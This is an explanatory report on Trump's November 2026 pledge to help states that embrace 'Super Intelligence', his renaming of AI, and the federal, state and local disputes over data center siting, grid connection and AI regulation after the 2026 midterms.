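# Trump's November 2026 pledge to work with states that embrace "Super Intelligence"

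## The post of November 6, 2026 and the powers at issue

On November 6, 2026, President Donald Trump promised to work with U.S. states that want to grow rich from "Super Intelligence", the name his administration had adopted in September for artificial intelligence (AI). He made the pledge in two sentences on Truth Social, his social network. Three days earlier, his Republican Party had lost its majority in both chambers of Congress, and several Democrats had won governorships after campaigning against data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The post has no legal force, but it may signal how the federal government means to treat the states in two existing disputes over where data centers may go and who may write the rules for AI companies.

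### The text and its date

Trump opens the post by writing, "As President, I am 100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". He promises to work with "the many States in the U.S." that "want to become RICH ...". He ends by writing that they "are GOLD" and that "only foolish leadership will say 'NO' to the riches they bring!"

Trump commits only to "work with" states that embrace "Super Intelligence," which could mean offering federal land, faster permits, or money, or just calling the governor. He calls the leaders of states that refuse foolish but does not threaten any consequences. He also does not specify which leaders he means. Governors and county boards can both refuse data centers, and some of the refusals on November 3 came directly from voters through local ballot measures.

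Trump's post appeared on Friday, November 6. Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026), which went online at 7:38 a.m. Eastern time that day, places the post on Friday, as does a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, published as The Express Tribune's *Trump declares full support for ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что полностью поддерживает развитие "сверхинтеллекта" в США* (2026) bears the time 15:33 in Moscow, or 7:33 a.m. in Washington. One widely read account, Porter's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (2026), wrongly puts the post at "early Thursday", which would be November 5.

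The number in a Truth Social post's web address encodes the time of posting, and for this post it shows 7:01 a.m. Eastern time on Friday. The same calculation for Trump (2026), a November 28 post defending the new name, matches the time recorded by an independent archive to the second. Porter also quotes something Trump did write on Thursday, about the stock market, and may have conflated the two.

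### The week of the election

In midterm elections, held halfway through a president's four-year term, voters choose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most of the country's governors. On election night, PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported that the Senate had changed hands. The Democrats ended up with 56 of its 100 seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Their House total rose as recounts finished. By December 4 they had 260 of 435 seats, with two races still open, which was the largest majority for either party in more than 30 years, according to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026).

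When Trump wrote the pledge, Republicans had about two months left in control of both chambers, because the new Congress takes office in January 2027. After that, neither party can legislate alone. Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats are roughly 30 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Any federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, so what the president and the states can each do alone matters more.

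Voters were angry about high prices and the war in Iran, and worried about corruption, ABC News reported. AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so the result should not be read as a referendum on it. But tough positions on data centers were part of the platforms of the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

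Investors took a day to react to this. Stocks rose on Wednesday, November 4, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the rise to relief that control of Congress was no longer in doubt. On Thursday the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies, lost more than 5%, or nearly 1,300 points according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026). That left the index almost 12% below its record close of October 6, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

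NPR put the money lost that day at "more than $2 trillion," The Straits Times at $2.5 trillion, and Gioino's headline at $3 trillion. These estimates probably cover different groups of companies at different hours. NPR and Gioino agree more closely on the cause, which both identify as investors' fear of policies that had not yet been enacted. NPR describes a fear that the incoming Congress would crack down on AI, and Gioino describes a fear that new Democratic governors would pause data center construction.

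On Thursday evening, at about 6:19 p.m. judging by the post's number, Trump blamed Democrats for the fall in the stock market. He wrote that the market had suffered "one of the Worst Days in History" because of the election, that Americans' retirement accounts had dropped, and that "it wasn't Republicans, it was Dumocrats." The financial press also linked the fall to the election. While trading was still going on, *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, was on course for its worst day since April 2025. In percentage terms, a fall of that size is far from the worst in history.

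The pledge followed not quite thirteen hours later and was probably related to the sell-off. Investors had spent Thursday worrying that states would stop building, and on Friday morning Trump told states that only fools would stop. However, he did not present the pledge as an answer to the sell-off, and the post does not mention the market or the Democrats.

### Reception

The post received little coverage. Apart from brief items abroad, articles came mainly from outlets that routinely cover Trump's posts, and most of those reprinted it with a few paragraphs of background. Two American outlets openly derided it. Raw Story cited an August poll in which 75% of Americans said they would oppose a new data center near their home. It also cited a $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., Trump's main fundraising committee, from Greg Brockman, the president of the AI company OpenAI, and his wife, Anna Brockman.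 Porter, in The Daily Beast, presented the post as a lecture from a president whom voters had just rejected. Previty (2026), in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, and the Anadolu report both focused more on the campaign to rename AI.

Kang (2026), in *AI data centers*, took the pledge most seriously, reading it as a call for state governments to build faster. That article, from the Los Angeles-based Korea Daily, also has Trump "pledging full federal support for participating states", which goes well beyond the post. Trump oddly uses the plural ("having them", "they are GOLD") for "Super Intelligence", which is singular. In translation, both the Korea Daily and RIA Novosti changed at least some of these plurals to "it", which hides the best clue to what Trump had in mind.

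None of these six reports includes a governor's reply or mentions an agency, program or sum of money. The only official comment is in Previty's article, where White House spokesperson Liz Huston defends the name "Super Intelligence" but does not discuss the promise to states.

The post may have drawn little interest partly because Trump had said much of it before. On August 31 he argued that data centers would make communities "successful and rich" (ABC News, *Let Data Reign*, 2026) and warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame" (Basu, *Let data reign*, 2026). The November post's references to gold and riches repeat what he had said about data centers, which is the main reason to think that "them" in the pledge also means data centers. Kang and Raw Story both read it that way.

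### What a data center is, and who can say no to one

A data center is a building full of servers. Websites and banks rely on data centers too, but AI needs far more of them, and bigger ones. To train an AI model, a company uses many thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months to run an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. Answering users' questions afterward takes more chips, running around the clock. The chips have to sit close together because they constantly exchange data. They turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so the building needs powerful cooling, often with water. The largest data centers, which the industry calls hyperscale, can use as much electricity as a city. According to Kang, neighbors worry most about higher power bills and water shortages.

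A company that wants to build a data center needs land, a large electricity connection and usually a water supply, and it has to request most of these from someone other than the president.

The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, including taxing, spending and regulating commerce between the states. The states keep the general power to govern, which covers most everyday law, including land use rules. Counties and cities have only the powers their state gives them, which commonly include zoning, the power to decide what kinds of buildings may go where. Siting, the decision on where a facility may go and on what conditions, is therefore mostly up to state and local governments, and a president who supports a data center cannot issue its zoning permit.

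A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. People often confuse its two forms. Ceiling preemption sets a rule that states may not exceed. Under the federal meat-inspection law, for instance, a state may not add its own requirements for how inspected slaughterhouses operate. Floor preemption sets a minimum and leaves more protective state laws standing. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states require employers to pay more. A politician who calls for "a federal standard" on AI could mean either, and a state that already has a strict law could lose it under a ceiling but would keep it under a floor.

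Preemption takes an act of Congress, or a rule that a federal agency makes under powers Congress has given it. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself cancel a state law. On September 29, for example, Trump ordered the renaming of AI, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*, the order binds only the agencies, so governors and newspapers can still say "AI".

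### Two disputes

"AI and the states" covers two disputes, which involve different laws and often different officials, though people tend to talk about them as one.

The siting dispute is about the construction of data centers. It takes place in county meetings, before the state commissions that regulate electricity, and lately in public votes. The developers' opponents are mostly neighbors and ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's bills. They often seek a moratorium, a temporary ban on building new data centers.

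The dispute over regulation is about what an AI company must test, disclose or refrain from doing, wherever its computers are. State legislatures write these laws, and the companies would rather follow one national rule than many. Trump (2025) sided with the companies in a post of November 18, 2025, complaining of "overregulation by the States" and demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

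Raw Story mentions one executive order for each dispute. The July 2025 order speeds up federal permits for data centers, so it applies to federal agencies and does not change the powers of county zoning boards. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws. Most of the pressure the administration has put on states therefore concerns regulation, while the pledge concerns siting if "them" means data centers.

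So a state can be on good terms with Washington in one dispute and on bad terms in the other. One state might offer cheap land and power to data center developers and also require AI companies to report dangerous failures. Under the pledge, it is one of the "many" willing states that Trump wants to work with, but the federal government could challenge its reporting law under Executive Order 14365. Another state might have no AI laws but a dozen counties that refuse to let anyone build data centers. Trump did not say in his two-sentence pledge which of these states he would rather help.

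## What "Super Intelligence" means in the post

Trump said he was "100% in favor" of "Super Intelligence", a term with two meanings. AI researchers use "superintelligence", one word, for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence", two capitalized words, for AI of every kind. Neither meaning fits easily with the rest of his sentence, in which states become rich by "having them".

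### The researchers' word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used it to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field, so a chess program that beats every living player does not qualify. The book is about how people might create such an intellect and why they might then fail to control it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had already described one way it could arise. A machine that is better than people at designing machines builds a better designer, which builds a still better one, and ability climbs very quickly. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement.

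AI companies define "superintelligence" differently, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, finds that they usually mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some of the people trying to build it also fear it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field.

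### From a post to an order

Trump used the new name on Monday, September 21, while attacking warnings like that one. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reports that in a Truth Social post he called the claim that AI will kill people a bigger hoax than climate change, and promised to "only encourage AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)". He treated the two terms as synonyms.

The next day he repeated much of the post in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly, replacing "AI" with the new name. He said "Whoever wins AI" and then corrected himself to "whoever wins SI", according to the transcription in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He said that all U.S. documents, and he hoped the world's, would use the new term from then on. He seemed unsure whether it would catch on: "Let's see if I have any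 power. Maybe I do and maybe I don't." Stan (2026) cautions in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’* that news outlets' transcriptions of the speech differ in places. The transcriptions agree about the renaming.

Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. "Superior intelligence" is not a standard term in AI research, so he was probably looking for a flattering name for the technology and happened to pick one that researchers were already using for something else.

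Trump signed the executive order on September 29, a week after the speech, and the White House published it as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's requirement that they also "not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". The order exempts existing regulations, contracts and grants, as well as historical records. The wording of statutes also stays the same, because a president cannot amend them.

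Trump defined "Super Intelligence" using Congress's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. In federal documents, the term therefore now includes a program that picks the next song in a playlist as well as the most powerful models.

This definition is temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the definition in the statute. The deadline was November 28, three weeks after the November 6 pledge, so the borrowed definition was presumably still official at the time of the pledge. Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy and AI compliance professionals.

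Agencies have mostly followed the rule. The State Department extended it to emails, speeches and official titles in an internal cable, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). But Giella found a State Department page that calls a program the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 winning projects have "AI" in their names.

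In a post whose number dates it to October 8, Trump called anyone who still used the old term "the enemy", Giella reports. On October 27, after complaining that The Wall Street Journal still wrote "artificial intelligence", he promised to ban the term "in all relevant documents, and everything else", as Previty quotes him. The September order already covered federal agencies, so he was either repeating it or referring to private speech. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that he did not say which. Banning newspapers from printing the term would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

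### The case for the new name, and the replies

Trump explained the name at the United Nations, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake, and it is not fake". The word can mean fake, but it can also mean man-made, as in artificial light. The computer scientist John McCarthy used it in the second sense when he chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a research workshop.

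The White House makes a better argument in its fact sheet on the order, objecting that the old name implies a tool that only copies human thinking, Stanciuc reports. In the order, Trump argues that "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced models, do much more than imitate people and "increasingly represent" a new era. White House spokesperson Liz Huston wants a name that conveys "the full promise and opportunities of this technology". This is at least arguable as a description of the best models, but Trump applied the name to every machine-based system in the statute, and almost none of those are frontier systems.

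Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, whose column Stan cites, thinks the name "Super Intelligence" is a distraction and that Trump's real message at the United Nations was that he does not want AI regulated, at home or abroad. The speech mostly supports his reading. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said, "We're gonna encourage it, not rein it in". But he left room for the Justice Department to step in if something goes wrong, which is a form of control, though only after the harm.

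California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with his own order, which requires state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu, also a California Democrat, promised on December 1 that the new Congress would not call AI "SI" either, except for a model that has reached or is close to superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

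### What a state would be "having"

The history makes clear what the administration generally means by "Super Intelligence," but leaves some doubt about what Trump meant on November 6, because "having them" and "They are GOLD" are odd things to write about a technology. He could have meant AI beyond human ability, the AI industry, or data centers, and what he promised depends considerably on which he meant.

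The two imaginary states described earlier help show how much. The strict host welcomes data centers but regulates the most advanced models, while the lenient refuser has no AI laws but turns away every data center.

**AI beyond human ability.** The plural can fit this reading, because researchers use "a superintelligence" to mean a single agent, so a state could in principle have several. Trump would then be pledging to speed up the development of machines that Wang doubts anyone could control. A state that agreed would be accepting the risk for every other state too, since such a machine would be unlikely to stay within state lines.

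Nobody was offering any state a superintelligence, so a governor could not refuse the riches it might bring. Voters had, however, been rejecting data centers that same week. This reading also reverses how Trump would treat the two imaginary states. A president who is "100% in favor" would have a complaint against the strict host, because it has put conditions on exactly the models that might become superintelligent. He would praise the lenient refuser, which has no objection to superintelligence but turns every data center away. That is hard to reconcile with anything he has said about data centers.

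The administration normally uses "Super Intelligence" to mean **the AI industry** as a whole. On its page *Lead the World in SI*, the White House claims credit for more than $2.7 trillion in "tech and SI investment" and refers to "America's SI Action Plan", which it published in 2025 as America's AI Action Plan. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

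If Trump used "Super Intelligence" to mean the AI sector, he was promising to help states attract AI business of any kind, including research labs, chip factories and company offices. A state that embraced it would be accepting the companies, and probably the administration's views on how to treat them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the September order. Stanciuc lists six leaders of the largest companies, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, whose signatures appear beside Trump's on the document Trump posted. They were probably endorsing an agreement with the White House rather than the order itself, since Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats the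 executives' accord as separate from the order.

Neither imaginary state could be sure whether the pledge covered it. The strict host gives the industry its buildings but also imposes rules it may not want. The lenient refuser could still have many AI start-ups that rent computing power from elsewhere. The word "them" is also still awkward, because an industry would be "it". "Them" could mean AI companies, but Trump does not mention companies anywhere in the post.

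Taking "Super Intelligence" to mean **data centers** fits the second half of the post almost perfectly, because a state can have, count and refuse data centers. The post's references to gold and riches also echo what Trump had said about data centers in August. On this reading, he was promising help with construction, and a willing state would be accepting the buildings without agreeing to anything about how companies train or test their models.

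The imaginary states are easy to classify this time. The state that hosts counts as willing even though its laws on models are strict, and the state that refuses has the "foolish leadership" even though its laws are lenient.

The main evidence against this reading is that the post does not contain the phrase "data centers", which Trump has used often. Grammatically, "them" can refer only to "Super Intelligence (SI)", a term that even the administration does not use to mean a building.

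Trump was probably thinking of AI in general when he started the sentence and of data centers by the time he reached "having them". People often shift like this in speech, and Trump writes much as he talks. If so, he approves of the whole technology but is offering help only with data centers. A state that hosts data centers but has strict rules for advanced models could then claim the help, but it would be unwise to read the post as approval of those rules.

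### Two meanings in one debate

Coverage of the pledge would alarm a reader who knows only the researchers' meaning of the term. Previty's headline describes Trump as "100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence". The Russian agency RIA Novosti translated the term with a word that Russian writers also use for superintelligence in the researchers' sense, so its headline can be read as the president of the United States endorsing machines smarter than humanity. RIA Novosti put the word in quotation marks, which helps a little, but only if the reader already knows about the renaming.

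In English, "Super Intelligence" differs from "superintelligence" only by a space and two capital letters, and the two sound the same in speech. Even careful writers drop the space and capitals. The summary of Dickey's article describes agencies switching to "superintelligence", one word, and so does Giella's headline, although the article beneath it explains the distinction.

The confusion matters most for people who want to restrict superintelligence and leave the rest of AI alone. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Giella reports. Researchers use the word for something that may not exist yet, but under the administration's usage the ban would cover the playlist program. An opponent could use that meaning to make the proposal sound absurd while quoting it accurately. Pollsters have a similar problem, because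 people who say they support "super intelligence" may be thinking of a chatbot that helps with homework.

There is no good evidence that Trump intended any of this. His stated reasons are about how the old name sounds, and "superior intelligence" would have caused much less confusion if his followers had chosen it. But the effect is convenient for him. In a speech at the United Nations, he mocked the people who say AI will kill everyone and gave ordinary AI the name of what many of them fear. On December 4, he came a little closer to their meaning of the term: "Sometimes it might be too super," he said of the technology. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

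Lawmakers can avoid confusion over the term more easily than headline writers can, because a bill can define its own terms. A state that wants to restrict superintelligence proper can list the abilities it means and ignore the federal name. This would be harder if Congress accepted a definition from Kratsios that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the statute. Federal law would then use the term for all AI, and anyone drafting limits on the more dangerous kind would need another word for it.

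## Who decides whether a data center is built, and which states want them

A governor who wanted to take up Trump's offer could not order a data center built, because many of the bodies that have to approve it do not answer to the governor. Trump also assumes in the pledge that "many States" want data centers, which was a safer assumption in 2025 than in November 2026.

### One project and its approvals

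Suppose a company wants to build a 500-megawatt data center on farmland outside a small town. That much power would supply roughly 400,000 American homes. The company usually applies to several authorities at once, and a single refusal can end the project.

The county or town controls zoning. If its rules reserve the land for farming, the company must request a rezoning or a conditional use permit, which allows an unusual building under conditions such as a noise limit. A planning commission holds hearings and makes a recommendation, and then elected officials vote. Judges seldom overturn a refusal to rezone. In some states, including Ohio, residents can petition for a public vote to reverse a rezoning.

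Local control varies widely. Some counties let companies build data centers "by right" on industrial land, so no elected official votes on the project. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, ended that practice in March 2025. Texas counties have almost no zoning power, so a developer who builds outside city limits may not need land-use approval from anyone.

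A state can usually overrule a town, but the legislature has to pass a law that takes back some of the town's zoning power. A governor generally cannot do this alone. Michigan passed such a law for wind and solar farms in 2023, letting the state utility commission approve large ones over a township's objection. Overruling local governments is harder in Ohio, where the constitution gives cities and villages "home rule", a right to govern themselves, although a law that applies statewide can still override a conflicting local rule.

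A data center next needs environmental permits, most of which state agencies issue, often under federal pollution laws that Washington lets the states administer. It needs an air pollution permit to run its backup generators, which are usually diesel, and may need other permits to draw or discharge water. An agency can normally refuse a permit only if the project would break a specific limit, so even an unpopular data center gets its permit if it meets the limits. In 2026, however, the governors of New York and Texas blocked projects at this step by telling their agencies to temporarily stop issuing permits.

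The state utility commission regulates the company that sells a data center its electricity. It rarely votes on the data center itself, but it sets the price and terms of service and often decides whether the utility may build a new power plant to supply the data center. In July 2025, for example, Ohio's commission required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Terms like these protect other ratepayers but can lead a developer to build elsewhere.

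In some states voters elect the commissioners, and they have begun to use that power. Georgia Democrats won two of the five seats on the state's Public Service Commission in 2025 and a third on November 3, 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The article is an opinion piece that sympathizes with the developers' opponents, but its seat count is easy to verify.

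The project may also need a federal permit. If construction would fill a protected stream or wetland, the Army Corps of Engineers has to approve it and can refuse. A developer can often avoid this by choosing a drier site or moving a building. The president has more direct control over federal permits than over the other steps, but many projects on private land need no major federal permit.

### Connecting to the grid

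The last approval is for connection to the high-voltage grid, where federal authority is strongest. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states and supervises six regional grid operators. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states, including Ohio. Most of Texas has a separate grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which is largely outside FERC's authority. A Texas governor could therefore tell ERCOT to stop connecting data centers, an order an Ohio governor could not give PJM.

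When a very large user asks for power, the grid operator and the local utility study whether existing lines and power plants can meet the extra demand and what upgrades would cost. The operator cannot refuse just because it dislikes data centers, but a slow study or a large bill for upgrades can have the same effect as a refusal.

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to find ways to connect large electricity users faster. His proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC responded by ordering each of the six grid operators to justify its current rules for these users or propose better ones within 60 days.

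FERC wanted faster studies, clearer costs, rules for data centers that sit next to their own power plants, and new kinds of service for data centers willing to use less power when the grid is strained. It worried that other customers would pay for the upgrades, so operators must draw up standard contracts with a minimum payment that rises with the number of megawatts requested, as Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains.

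The orders also define the split between federal and state power more clearly than FERC had before. FERC claims exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large users, including the studies and network upgrades. States keep authority over retail sales, which companies may make them, and, in Van Ness Feldman's summary, "any siting decisions and construction associated with the large load project". FERC can therefore shorten the wait for a connection, but it has not claimed any power to make a county accept a data center.

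In *Chairman Swett's Remarks* (2026), FERC chairman Laura Swett defended issuing six regional orders instead of one national rule. She argued that a national rule would have taken too long and would have needed regional exceptions anyway. She pointed to an earlier rule on connecting power plants, which FERC first suggested in 2021 and grid operators had still not fully carried out in June 2026. The six regions cover nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand under FERC's rates, and Swett left open the possibility of a national rule later.

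Respect for state authority has already caused one delay. On October 9, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have let the grid operator cut power to large users that did not bring matching new power plants. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

PJM and other major operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The June orders set a deadline of August 17 and allowed up to 90 days' delay, so the operators seem to have used nearly all the time available. The orders also gave the public 30 days to comment on each filing, and if FERC keeps to that, it is unlikely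 to rule before mid-December. The rules for connecting a 500-megawatt data center were still unsettled a month after the pledge.

### Three states that tried to stop

New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centers. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an executive order directing the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete applications for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. The pause lasts for up to a year while another agency studies the effects of these data centers, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*.

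Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* says the order covers only permits that the environmental agency has discretion to grant and does not prohibit data centers. A developer whose application was already complete can presumably continue. The Associated Press report that ABC11 published as *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) therefore overstates the order in its opening, which says that "no large data centers can be built" in the state during that year.

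The order still affects a great deal of planned construction. By May, data center developers had asked New York's grid operator for nearly 12 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*. The state uses roughly 31 gigawatts on a hot summer afternoon. Many of the requests are probably speculative, because developers often apply in several places for a single data center.

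On June 4 the New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which included a one-year moratorium on certain permits and new obligations for developers. The Senate approved it 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul's order is narrower than the bill, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). It is also easier to undo, since a governor can withdraw an order at any time.

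Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by September 2, seven weeks after she signed the order, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). New York governors often leave difficult bills until the last weeks of the year. In June, the bill received two more votes in each chamber than it would need to override a veto, but New York's legislature very rarely overrides a governor.

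Maine's legislature acted before New York's. In April 2026 it passed a moratorium until November 2027 on data centers of more than 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She did not object to a pause in principle.

In November 2025, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026 he was telling regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electrical equipment built to serve them. On August 3 he ordered ERCOT to hold up new data center connections to the grid until each developer had passed an audit of its power, water, ownership and tax breaks. He extended the moratorium to environmental permits on September 21 (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The extension seems to have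 been aimed at developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants on site.

State agencies may not have followed Abbott's order strictly. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The environmental agency replied that it was complying, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). Both claims could be true if some of the 35 actions were routine steps on permits the agency had not yet issued.

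Abbott was running for reelection amid anger over data centers. He may have meant the moratorium to last only through the campaign, but he had tied it to the audits rather than to a date. Abbott, a Republican, was blocking new data centers in Texas, which had perhaps the largest construction boom in the country, when Trump wrote that only "foolish leadership" would refuse them.

Legislators elsewhere have mostly proposed restrictions without passing them. In 2026, legislators in at least a dozen states introduced bills for a moratorium on data centers. Linklaters counts more than 300 bills related to data centers, but that is a poor measure of opposition because it can include bills to attract them with tax breaks.

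### The votes of November 3

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the data centers. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these figures from CNBC and the election site Ballotpedia. Ruddock counts 13 states, perhaps because she includes votes held earlier in the year.

Some of the 40 measures asked voters to support a data center, and voters rejected them. One Nevada community turned down a proposal to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area, and one in New Jersey voted against an advisory question supporting data centers, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Illinois had seven measures, a mix of moratoriums, restrictions and advisory questions. Advisory votes tell officials what residents think but do not bind them.

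Other measures were stronger. A Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, so a future council cannot repeal it by an ordinary vote.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 ballot measures. Trapnell reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and that five other places, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright. Costello and Nissley (2026) describe the statewide pattern as overwhelming in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*. A founder of Conserve Ohio, which campaigned for ten of the measures, told Ruddock that several had won more than 70% of the vote.

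In Piqua, Ohio, a city of about 20,000, Meta plans a $1 billion data center that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts of power, and residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it, according to Stanciuc.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers. Applied Digital had begun building a large data center campus there in 2025. The vote is weak evidence that people become more supportive of data centers once their town has one, because Piqua's voters were also judging a specific project.

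These votes do not show what voters across the 10 states think. Ohio and Illinois account for 28 of the 41 measures, and Ohio, which had 21, has more than 2,000 cities, villages and townships. Places where opponents had organized well enough to get a question on the ballot were also more likely to vote against data centers. PBS News noted that most midterm ballots contained no question on data center regulation.

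Opposition to data centers appears widespread in Ohio, where local governments had adopted 125 moratoriums on them before the election, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. A developer refused in one county can move to the next, but 125 moratoriums start to limit what the state can offer, whatever its governor wants.

Opponents hope to put a statewide ban on big data centers to voters in 2027 as an amendment to Ohio's constitution. Ohio requires petitioners to collect signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Record turnout in November, which included the people who voted against data centers, has therefore increased the number of signatures the campaign needs. Kasler (2026) reports this problem in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*.

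### What the new governors promised

Mansoor (2026) says in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that the Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia all promised moratoriums on new data centers. The evidence that they did is stronger for two of them than for the third.

Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, campaigned on a data center moratorium that would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, Stanciuc reports. The legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027, and the legislature normally meets only every other year. If it fails to agree, Hinojosa will have to call a special session, give up the moratorium or extend it until 2029. She can start by leaving Abbott's orders in place. She would also have to decide how far a moratorium should apply to projects already under construction, such as Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt site meant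 mostly to serve the AI company Anthropic.

In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a statewide pause on data center construction, according to Ruddock. Bottoms could probably hold up state environmental permits, as Hochul and Abbott did. Stopping work at sites that already have permits would be much harder without a new law. The state's utility commission, now under Democratic control, could also raise developers' costs even without a moratorium.

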